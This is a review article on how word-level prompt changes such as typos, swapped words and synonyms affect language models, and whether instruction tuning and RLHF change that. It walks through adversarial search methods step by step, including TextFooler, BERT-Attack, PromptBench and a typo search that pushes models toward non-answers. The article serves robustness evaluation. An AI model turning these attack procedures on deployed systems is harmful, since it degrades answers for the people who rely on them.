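# Robustness of large language models to word-level changes in the prompt, and how instruction tuning and RLHF affect it

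## Word-level changes to a prompt, and the stages of training a model

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces further text in reply. People typing prompts sometimes hit the wrong key, put two words in the wrong order, or choose an odd word where a common one would do. Human readers mostly understand the text without noticing, but these changes often affect language models, and a typo in a question can lead to a worse or wrong answer. Researchers call such a small change a perturbation, and they call a model robust to the extent that its answers stay as good after the change as before. Standard tests of ability tend to hide the problem because their questions don't contain these errors.

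Most publicly used models are trained further after they first learn to predict text. It is not obvious whether this further training makes them more or less sensitive to word-level changes in a prompt, and part of the difficulty is how to measure the damage those changes do.

### One question and its variants

Take the question "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, altered in these ways, among others:

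| Change | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Misspelling | what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh? |
| Swapped words | what is in meaning of veronica the english? |
| Synonym | what is the meaning that veronica in english? |

The last is a poor specimen, since "that" is no synonym of "of". A better one would put "definition" in place of "meaning".

A perturbation is semantics-preserving if a human reader would take the altered prompt to mean what the original meant. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a checkable rule that the change must not alter the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. It is hard to guarantee that a change meets this rule. For example, somebody who sees only "vejonica" cannot be sure that the writer meant "veronica" and not some other name. In *perturber*, a software library with a catalogue of 68 perturbations,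 Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether texts meant the same before and after each change. It judged the meaning to be the same in every case for formatting changes, such as doubled spaces, and in 74% of cases for word-level changes. The test used only six source texts, so the 74% figure is rough. Still, some apparent fragility may be a model answering a question whose meaning has changed.

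Strictly speaking, a misspelling is a character-level change, but papers classify it differently. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, put typos at the character level and synonyms at the word level. Most papers group the two. Tran's word-level family includes both, the "word manipulation" group of Romanou and colleagues includes typos as well as split and merged words, and Wang and colleagues treat all the changes in the table as word-level. The broad grouping is reasonable because each of these changes affects a word or two and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, but a "word-level" result may include typos in one paper and not in another.

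### Why one wrong letter matters

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens rather than letters. Tokens are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them. Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). Common words tend to become single tokens, and the same word always produces the same tokens.

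A misspelled word usually has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into several. In the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, "doctor" is one token, while the typo "doctro" becomes "do", "ct" and "ro" (*TokSuite*, 2025). One of the pieces can also be a word with a different meaning. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token, whose misspelling "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg".

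A typo in a familiar word therefore reaches the model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, from which it has to recover the word. Swapping two words keeps nearly all the tokens but changes their order. Substituting a synonym usually replaces one ordinary word with another and leaves the sentence well formed. There is no reason to expect a model to handle all these changes equally well.

### Typical errors and worst-case errors

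An experimenter also has to choose which words to damage. One way is to pick words and letters at random, which estimates the harm that a careless typist would meet on average. The other is to search for the change that hurts the model most, and the result of such a search is an adversarial perturbation. Zhu and colleagues write the search as a maximization:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big]$$

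Here *P* is the instruction, *δ* is the change to it, and *C* is the set of allowed changes, for instance typos only. Each *x* is an item in the dataset *D* with the correct answer *y*, and the loss *L* grows as the response of the model *f* gets further from *y*. The goal is to find the allowed change that causes the highest loss over the whole dataset.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares typos chosen by a search with random ones. The search finds the words that most influence the model's output and generates candidate typos in them (a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space). It keeps the candidate that makes the model most likely to reply that it cannot answer, then repeats the process on the edited prompt. Four such edits cut the average accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model,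 by 11.9 points over three reasoning benchmarks, while random typos cut it by 2.6. The larger Vicuna-33B lost 9.7 and 0.6 points respectively, even though the search had been run on Mistral.

Some of that gap comes from where the edits fall and some from which tokens they insert. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the second factor in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They filled the same randomly chosen positions in a text either with random tokens or with tokens that a search had picked to do harm. The searched tokens did more damage in all six small models tested. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's average prediction error (its negative log-likelihood, where higher is worse) rose from 3.92 on clean text to 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with searched ones. Neither kind of replacement preserved meaning, so this is evidence about the power of search, not about the effect of typos.

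Zhu and colleagues present the prompts they found by search as a simulation of ordinary users' mistakes. The comparison by Gan and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, at least as a guide to how often such mistakes occur, because a user can make any one of those typos but will seldom make the worst four together. Worst-case figures suit someone who expects an attacker, but they overstate the harm in everyday use, probably by a lot.

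### From base model to tuned model

The first stage of training produces a base model. Developers adjust the model on a very large body of text to raise the probability that it assigns to each next token, given the tokens before it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining mix for OLMo 2, a family of models with a fully public recipe, contains about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions. On a web page, the question about veronica might come before an answer or before ten more questions about names, and a base model can reasonably continue either way.

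Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. For InstructGPT, an early and influential example, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's API and some written by hired labelers, who also wrote the responses. Later datasets are far larger and rely less on people. The dataset for the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 has 939,104 prompts and combines existing instruction datasets with synthetic data.

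The next step needs a way to score responses. Labelers at OpenAI ranked several responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. If *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the response that the labeler preferred and *y_l* the one that lost, the training minimizes the following loss, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

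$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a reward of zero has no particular meaning. This makes a percentage fall in reward hard to interpret.

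In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the language model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. This keeps its output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts, all from users of the interface and none with a human-written answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a different recipe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They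 trained their reward model on choices that crowdworkers made during open-ended conversations, and had no supervised stage like InstructGPT's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible model under the RLHF objective already determines the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss makes the extra term cancel, and leaves a loss in terms of the language model alone:

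$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Training on it starts from the reference model, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and needs no separate reward model. The preferences need not come from people. For the 7B version of OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues collected responses from a pool of 20 models to about 367,000 prompts and had GPT-4o rate the responses. Several recent recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the response is correct. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers then need no reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal.

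A tuned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning, with or without RLHF or DPO afterwards. The line between base and tuned models is not always sharp, because pretraining can also include instructions with their answers. Such data made up about a sixth of the text in the last phase of pretraining for the 7B version of OLMo 2.

None of these objectives, as written, compares a prompt with a misspelled copy of itself. How a tuned model handles "vejonica" is therefore a by-product of training for something else, and tuning could make the model either more or less tolerant of typos. Carefully written demonstrations contain far fewer spelling mistakes than web text, so tuning might reduce a tolerance that the model acquired in pretraining. But real users' prompts contain typos too, and a labeler who ranks responses to a garbled question will presumably favour the one that answers the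 intended question.

### Two ways to count the loss

The simplest measure of harm is the absolute drop: the score on clean prompts minus the score on perturbed ones. The drop rate divides that by the clean score:

$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{perturbed}}{\text{clean}} = 1 - \frac{\text{perturbed}}{\text{clean}}$$

Zhu and colleagues reported their results this way, and the measure is still used. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies it to a score for how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text.

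Both measures record only the net change. Tran found that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed around fifty of each model's answers on a science benchmark. Accuracy stayed almost the same for every model tested, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The two measures can also disagree with each other. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 questions, first clean and then misspelled:

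| Model | Clean | Misspelled | Absolute drop | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 32 | 8 points | 20% |
| Tuned | 80 | 68 | 12 points | 15% |

The tuned model is more fragile when measured by absolute drop, but the base model is more fragile when measured by drop rate. Both measures are reasonable. The absolute drop is the number of correct answers users lose to misspelling, which is 12 in 100 for the tuned model and 8 in 100 for the base model. The drop rate takes into account how many answers the model got right without misspelling. The base model got only 40 in 100 right, so it lost a fifth of its correct answers.

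Other reasonable measures do not settle which model is more robust. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, blind guessing gets 25 right. The base model's margin above that score falls from 15 to 7, a loss of more than half, while the tuned model's falls from 55 to 43, a loss of 22%. But the tuned model has the larger relative increase in mistakes, with 60% more (32, up from 20) compared with 13% more for the base model (68, up from 60). The tuned model still gets more of the misspelled questions right than the base model gets of the clean ones.

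## Adversarial word substitution on labelled benchmarks: from TextFooler to PromptBench

Before chatbots, researchers looked for word changes that would make classifiers fail. A classifier reads a text and outputs one label from a short list. The usual target was BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Google pretrained BERT to fill in missing words, and researchers then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of a single task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Unlike instruction tuning, this produces a model that can do only that task and takes no instructions. Labelled benchmarks made attacks easy to score, because an attack succeeded if it changed the model's label from right to wrong, and nobody had to judge the quality of an answer.

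### How the search works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later benchmarks reused many times. It needs no access to the inside of the target model, only the score that the model gives to each label. For a text *X* with the correct label *Y*, the importance of a word is the fall in the correct label's score *F* when that word is missing:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

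If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the rise in the new label's score counts as well. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Rank the words by importance and discard function words such as "the".
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 substitutes from a set of word vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together. The cosine similarity between the two words must be above 0.7, where 1 means identical direction.
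3. Discard substitutes with a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining substitute into the sentence, and discard it if a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new sentence as too unlike the old one.
5. If any survivor flips the label, choose the one whose sentence stays closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that leaves the model least confident, and return to step 2 with the next word.

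BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about one word in six replaced. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Most of the drop came from the choice of which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random and replaced those, BERT still got 68.3% of the reviews and 59.2% of the SNLI items right.

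Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept this outline but took the substitutes from a pretrained BERT, using the words to which it assigns the highest probability at the chosen position. The candidates therefore depend on the surrounding sentence, whereas TextFooler draws on the same neighbours for a word wherever it occurs. BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech check and needs fewer queries to the target model. On long film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, with 454 queries per review. TextFooler cut it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%, with 1,134 queries.

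A word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. "Good" and "bad", for example, fit most of the same gaps. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only for sentiment tasks, and they acknowledge that some substitutes are still antonyms or unrelated words. One of the successful attacks they print changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The model judged that the first sentence contradicted "All of the rooms have balconies off of them" and that the second was neutral, which is not obviously a mistake.

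### Whether the meaning survives

Both teams asked people to label samples of the altered texts. For TextFooler, human labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI. For BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on film reviews, and from 90% to 70% on MNLI, another inference dataset. So even by the teams' own figures, some of the altered texts that fooled the model also led people to choose a different label.

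Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) judged the examples much more harshly in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They showed crowdworkers substitutions from four attacks on BERT, with the changed word highlighted in a short stretch of text, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 7% of BERT-Attack's scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree".

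An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every replacement was valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where *p(i)* is the share of attacks that replace *i* words and *q* is the share of single replacements that preserve meaning. With *q* at 24%, an attack that replaces three words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. The totals came to about 4% for TextFooler, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for the worst method, hence the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

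The formula wrongly treats replacements as independent, though Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too generous to the attacks. A more serious objection is that their standard is stricter than a labelled benchmark requires. Changing "director" to "producer" in a negative film review alters the meaning but leaves the review negative, so a classifier that then labels it positive is still wrong. They also list a minimum word similarity of 0.5 for TextFooler, where the original paper gives 0.7, so the version they tested may have been looser. The 96% to 99% figure therefore can't be read as the share of cases in which BERT was right after all, but it does refute the idea that a reader would barely notice the changes these attacks make.

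Rerunning the attacks under stricter rules gives better evidence. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, used human ratings to set the similarity thresholds, and the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Hauser's team made a milder change, requiring BERT-Attack's substitutes to have a word similarity of at least 0.5. Its success rate dropped from 79% to 21% on news topics and from 93% to 50% on Yelp reviews. Most of the apparent fragility therefore depended on bad synonyms, but a 50% success rate is hard to reconcile with the claim in the Hauser paper's title that BERT is robust.

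Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, found the same problem with typos. Their annotators accepted 20.0% of examples from a synonym attack, 25.5% from a context-based attack like BERT-Attack, and 31.5% from a typo attack. In one of their examples, BERT-Attack changes "I love the way" to "I hate the way", and the resulting change in the model's prediction from positive to negative is counted as a success.

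They also criticized the usual score, which counts a model as failing on a text if it misclassifies any altered version. In one test, they generated at least 100 versions of each text by rule, with no search. The model was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which had an accuracy of 95.3% on the unaltered texts. At the lowest level of perturbation, it classified 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it classified every version correctly for only 35.5% of the texts.

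Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tried to fix the method by having people check the examples. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, alters five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English comprehension tests. It uses 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a typo generator called TextBugger. Their main finding is that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well.

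That figure overstates the share of examples that annotators rejected, because a program had already removed 60% to 80% of the total. It removed examples that failed to fool all three target models, and word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. These criteria have little directly to do with meaning. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. Of these examples, Wang and colleagues dropped about 30% to 40% because fewer than four annotators agreed, and another 20% to 30% because the annotators settled on a different label from the original. The annotation stage therefore still rejected 50% to 70% of the examples that people saw.

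Typos confused the annotators less than synonyms did. On film reviews, their agreement before filtering was 0.50 for TextBugger's typos and 0.20 for TextFooler's synonyms, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably because a reader can usually recover a misspelled word, but a wrong synonym gives no clue to the word it replaced.

The large version of BERT scored 33.7 on AdvGLUE, against 85.8 on GLUE. Its AdvGLUE score is low partly because the benchmark included generated examples only if they had fooled BERT and two RoBERTa-based models. Zhu and colleagues later reported that GPT-4 got 66.9% right on AdvGLUE and 81.5% on the clean tasks, a gap of 15 points compared with BERT's 52. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the examples were not selected to fool GPT-4.

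### From the test item to the instruction

A large language model, unlike a fine-tuned classifier, needs an instruction for what to do with a text. Zhu and colleagues applied the existing attacks to that instruction without changing the test items. The same instruction comes before every item in a dataset, so one altered word in it can cause hundreds of wrong answers. They released their benchmark as PromptBench in June 2023 and later renamed it PromptRobust. The figures here come from the July 2024 version.

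| Level | Methods | Change to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger, DeepWordBug | Typos inside words |
| Word | TextFooler, BERT-Attack | Supposed synonyms, or words that fit the context |
| Sentence | CheckList, StressTest | A random string, or a phrase such as "and true is true", added at the end |
| Semantic | Translation into English from six languages | The whole instruction reworded |

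The benchmark reports a performance drop rate, which is the drop rate defined earlier, calculated from the total clean and attacked scores over a whole dataset. In classification, a response scores 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. In reading comprehension and translation, the score measures overlap with a reference answer. A negative drop rate means the attack raised the score.

The benchmark has 13 datasets covering eight tasks: sentiment, grammar, duplicate questions, inference, exam questions, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. Zhu and colleagues began with nine models but dropped three from the main results because they did badly even with clean instructions. Dolly-6B, for example, scored 0.5% on duplicate questions. The other two, Cerebras-GPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B, are base models, so the main comparison contains only tuned models.

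Word-level attacks did the most harm. The results section gives an average drop of 33%, and the accompanying table gives 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-Attack. The introduction of the same version says 39%, which does not match. Character-level attacks cost 17% to 21%. But an average over such different models says little about any one of them:

| Model | Drop under TextFooler | Drop under BERT-Attack |
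|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 14% | 16% |
| Flan-T5-large (0.8B) | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 68% | 74% |
| Vicuna-13B | 80% | 84% |

Vicuna's result probably has more to do with answer format than with understanding. With clean instructions, it averaged 21% on a two-way sentiment task where guessing would give 50%. A model can score that far below chance only if many of its replies are not usable labels or if it systematically swaps the two labels. Zhu and colleagues attacked only the best-performing instructions, so Vicuna started from a higher score in the experiment. But they found that attacked instructions produced incoherent replies as well as wrong labels.

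The two Flan models, both fine-tuned on large collections of tasks, did well for their size. They may have recognized the task from the test item and relied less on the instruction. In line with this, adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop over all attacks and models from about a third to 21%. GPT-4's figures overstate its robustness because running the search on GPT-4 itself cost too much, so it was tested on instructions that the search had found by attacking ChatGPT. Such transferred attacks are generally weak. BERT-Attack instructions made for ChatGPT reduced Flan-T5-large's performance by only 5%, compared with 21% for instructions made for Flan-T5-large itself.

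The benchmark has the same validity problem as the attacks it uses. Five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable, far more than the 20% to 32% that Chen, Gao and colleagues reported. Zhu and colleagues tuned both word-level attacks to find closer synonyms, which may explain part of the difference. Lenient judging seems to explain some of it too, since the volunteers accepted a change from "Resolve the following mathematical question" to "Resolve the following mathematical answer". In another printed example, TextFooler changed the instruction so that the model had to "calculate the address" of a problem instead of the answer. Leaving out the instructions that annotators had rejected lowered the performance drops from word-level attacks only slightly, to 29% and 31%, but if the annotators were lenient, some invalid instructions may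 have remained.

In a side experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, a base model, with its chat version, which did better under attack on sentiment classification. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning can serve as a defence. The evidence is thin because it covers one small model on an easy task, and the chat version may simply have been more accurate to begin with. All of these models are now old, and Romanou and colleagues have since tested small prompt changes on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

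### Successive OpenAI models

OpenAI's early models seemed to offer a better chance to see what each stage of training does, because the company released several in a row and described how it had made them. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the lineage in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 from the base model davinci by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers gave top ratings. A second base model, code-davinci-002, had also learned from billions of lines of code. The same kind of fine-tuning turned it into text-davinci-002, and OpenAI then used RLHF to produce text-davinci-003. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo followed.

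They tested these models on 21 datasets with TextFlint, a toolkit that applies ready-made changes to test items and, as used here, does not search for the most damaging one. The models were similarly robust except on a task about opinions on particular features of a product, where text-davinci-003 seemed less robust than text-davinci-002. After one of the changes to laptop reviews, aimed at features other than the one in question, the earlier model's score fell by 33 points and the later one's by 43. With three worked examples in the prompt, however, the losses were 31 and 29 points, so the test without examples could, on its own, have suggested that RLHF damages robustness.

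A companion study has a test closer to word substitution. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) replaced words in reading-comprehension questions with a masked language model's guesses, much as BERT-Attack does but without the search. These are the scores with three worked examples, on a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct answer:

| Model | Tuning | Clean | Perturbed | Drop rate |
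|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised | 85.4 | 74.8 | 12.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised, on a newer base model | 82.9 | 71.6 | 13.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | Supervised, then RLHF | 89.6 | 79.9 | 10.8% |

The model with RLHF loses slightly less by either measure. But each score averages three wordings of the prompt, and text-davinci-002's scores varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 to 11 points. Differences of two or three points in the drop rate are well within that variation. Some of the word replacements will also have changed the question, as they did in BERT-Attack.

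*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on altered test items from AdvGLUE and altered instructions from PromptBench, and found no steady improvement. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 classified 19% of film reviews correctly with a clean instruction and 4% with an altered one. The other two versions fell from 87% to 56% and from 74% to 43%. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the November version often ignored the required answer format.

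For GPT-4 the altered instructions mattered less than the choice of version. These are its accuracies on MNLI with three worked examples:

| GPT-4 version | Clean instruction | Altered instruction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| November 2023 | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| January 2024 | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| April 2024 | 68.5% | 65.2% |

The last version scored about 17 points lower than the one before it on clean instructions, and the attack lowered its score by only another 3. The drop rate can also mislead in the opposite direction. Llama-3-70B-instruct had the worst accuracy on one inference dataset because its answers did not match the expected labels, but it often had the best drop rate because its accuracy had little room to fall. Scoring open answers for quality, as some later work does with a reward model, avoids this problem.

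None of these comparisons can show the effect of instruction tuning or RLHF, because that would require two models that differ only in the stage being tested. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 differ in their base model as well as their tuning, and OpenAI never said how the training of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differed. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 seem closer to such a pair, but Ye and colleagues could not find out which tasks the supervised stage had included. If it included sentiment classification, good results on altered film reviews might come from practice at the task rather than a general tolerance of odd wording.

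Even less is public about the dated versions. Liu and colleagues noticed that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was also the most resistant of the three to requests designed to get round its safety rules. They guessed, but could not test, that new safety systems had made it worse at classification. On 16 February 2024 the name gpt-3.5-turbo began to point to a different version, and their weekly scores jumped, so two papers that name the same model may not have tested the same version.

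## Brittlebench: small prompt changes tested on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open models

Brittlebench, a benchmark from Meta, makes most of its changes at random or by a fixed rule, whereas PromptBench searched for damaging wordings. In the October 2026 version, Romanou and colleagues report more than 1,800 runs on eight models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Qwen 3 models and three Llama models. They did not test any base model alongside its own tuned version, so the results indicate how fragile current models are but not which stage of training made them fragile.

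### What Brittlebench changes

Brittlebench alters the questions of eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. The other two ask for longer answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. The changes fall into four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted function words such as "of", split words, merged words, extra spaces |
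| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | The question reworded by GPT-4o: its words, its syntax, or freely |

The word-level changes are heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, a far higher rate than most people's. One spacing change inserts one to ten spaces after about one character in ten, often inside words.

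To check that the altered questions could still be answered, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted function words, splits and merges). GPT-5 judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Only five failed, and in one kind of failure, a split broke up a phrase such as "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 found almost no failures, most of the remaining 6% must be questions that the experts marked as losing information and GPT-5 did not. The true preservation rate is therefore probably nearer 95%. Tran's much lower figure of 74% for word-level changes came from a stricter test of whether the two texts had the same meaning.

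### How much accuracy the models lose

For each change, Romanou and colleagues averaged the fall in accuracy over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their headline figure for a group is the fall from whichever change in that group did the most harm to that model. These are the word-level results for four of the models, without worked examples in the prompt. The drop rate is worked out from the paper's figures:

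| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest drop (points) | Change responsible | Drop from typos (points) | Drop rate (largest drop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | Runs of spaces | 4.28 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | Typos | 9.32 | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | Typos | 7.54 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | Runs of spaces | 9.32 | 21.7% |

The headline drops are not directly comparable, because one model's comes from typos and another's from stray spaces. On typos alone, Claude lost less than half as much as GPT-5. GPT-5 and the small Llama model lost the same number of points, but they started from very different scores on the unchanged prompts. The uncertainty is also large. Resampling the six benchmarks gave 95% intervals for the largest drop of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The figures are good evidence that all these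 models lose accuracy, but they don't reliably show which one loses most.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that Romanou and colleagues say many evaluations use to save computation. This probably lowered its accuracy, since it scored below the smallest Qwen model (75.7%), which has 4 billion parameters, on the unchanged prompts. GPT-5 also lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under every paraphrase, every augmentation and even extra spaces around punctuation, while Claude lost 0.2 points from the extra spaces. So perhaps only half of GPT-5's 9-point loss from typos comes from the typos themselves, and the rest from general instability in this setting.

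Brittlebench treats synonym substitution as a kind of paraphrasing, and it did little harm. Changing the vocabulary lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for Claude and 0.5 for Qwen 32B, and raised it by 2.7 for Llama 8B. These effects are much smaller than TextFooler's, but TextFooler selects synonyms that make the model fail, while GPT-4o chose these only to fit the context. The researchers note that GPT-4o may even have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

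Word-level changes lowered scores much more on programming than on mathematics. On HumanEval, Qwen 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. On the mathematics problems, Qwen lost 14.9 points and Llama only 3.2. In the programming tasks, the models copied the damaged words into their code. One printed example contains "numbe r" where the program needs the variable name "number", and such code cannot run even if the logic is right.

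Small prompt changes can reorder the models in a benchmark ranking. Among the six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Typos gave an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the original order, where 1 means an identical order. With six models, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth gives about the same correlation. When the prompt included worked examples, the correlation rose to 0.95, but the mildest changes still reordered the models on roughly half the tasks. Extra spaces around punctuation, one of the mildest changes, moved no open model's average by more than 1.3 points, so many of these reorderings must have been between nearly tied models. The 63% figure is therefore a better reason to doubt small leads than to doubt rankings in general.

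### Whether reasoning helps

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, may give it more chance to correct a typo such as "vejonica" for "veronica". Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Reasoning raised accuracy on unaltered questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and cut the average drop on altered ones from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The benefit is statistically significant but small. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning 2 to 3 points out of 100 lower on altered questions.

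A newer model gave the opposite result. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typos into 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K, a reading test, a test of physical common sense and a test of choosing how a passage continues. They ran GPT-5.4 with its built-in reasoning off and then on high:

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring-key typos | Swapped letters |
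|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |

Neighbouring-key typos lowered scores by 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 points with it off. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. But they used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference amounts to 22 questions out of 400, and 17 of those come from the passage-continuation test. On the physical common-sense test, reasoning halved the loss. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, also found reasoning models less robust to noise in most of its scenarios. Reasoning does not reliably protect against typos, but the evidence that it makes their effect worse is still weak.

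Some of these errors can hardly be blamed on the model, because swapping neighbouring characters in GSM8K can turn one number into another without any reader being able to tell. Among problems that four open models had solved when clean, swaps that involved a number led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. Prompt length does not explain the 33%. Adding fillers such as "um" left Qwen 3.5 9B at 84.0% on GSM8K, almost the same as its clean score of 84.5%, while swapping letters lowered it to 56.9%.

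### Separating hard questions from brittle answers

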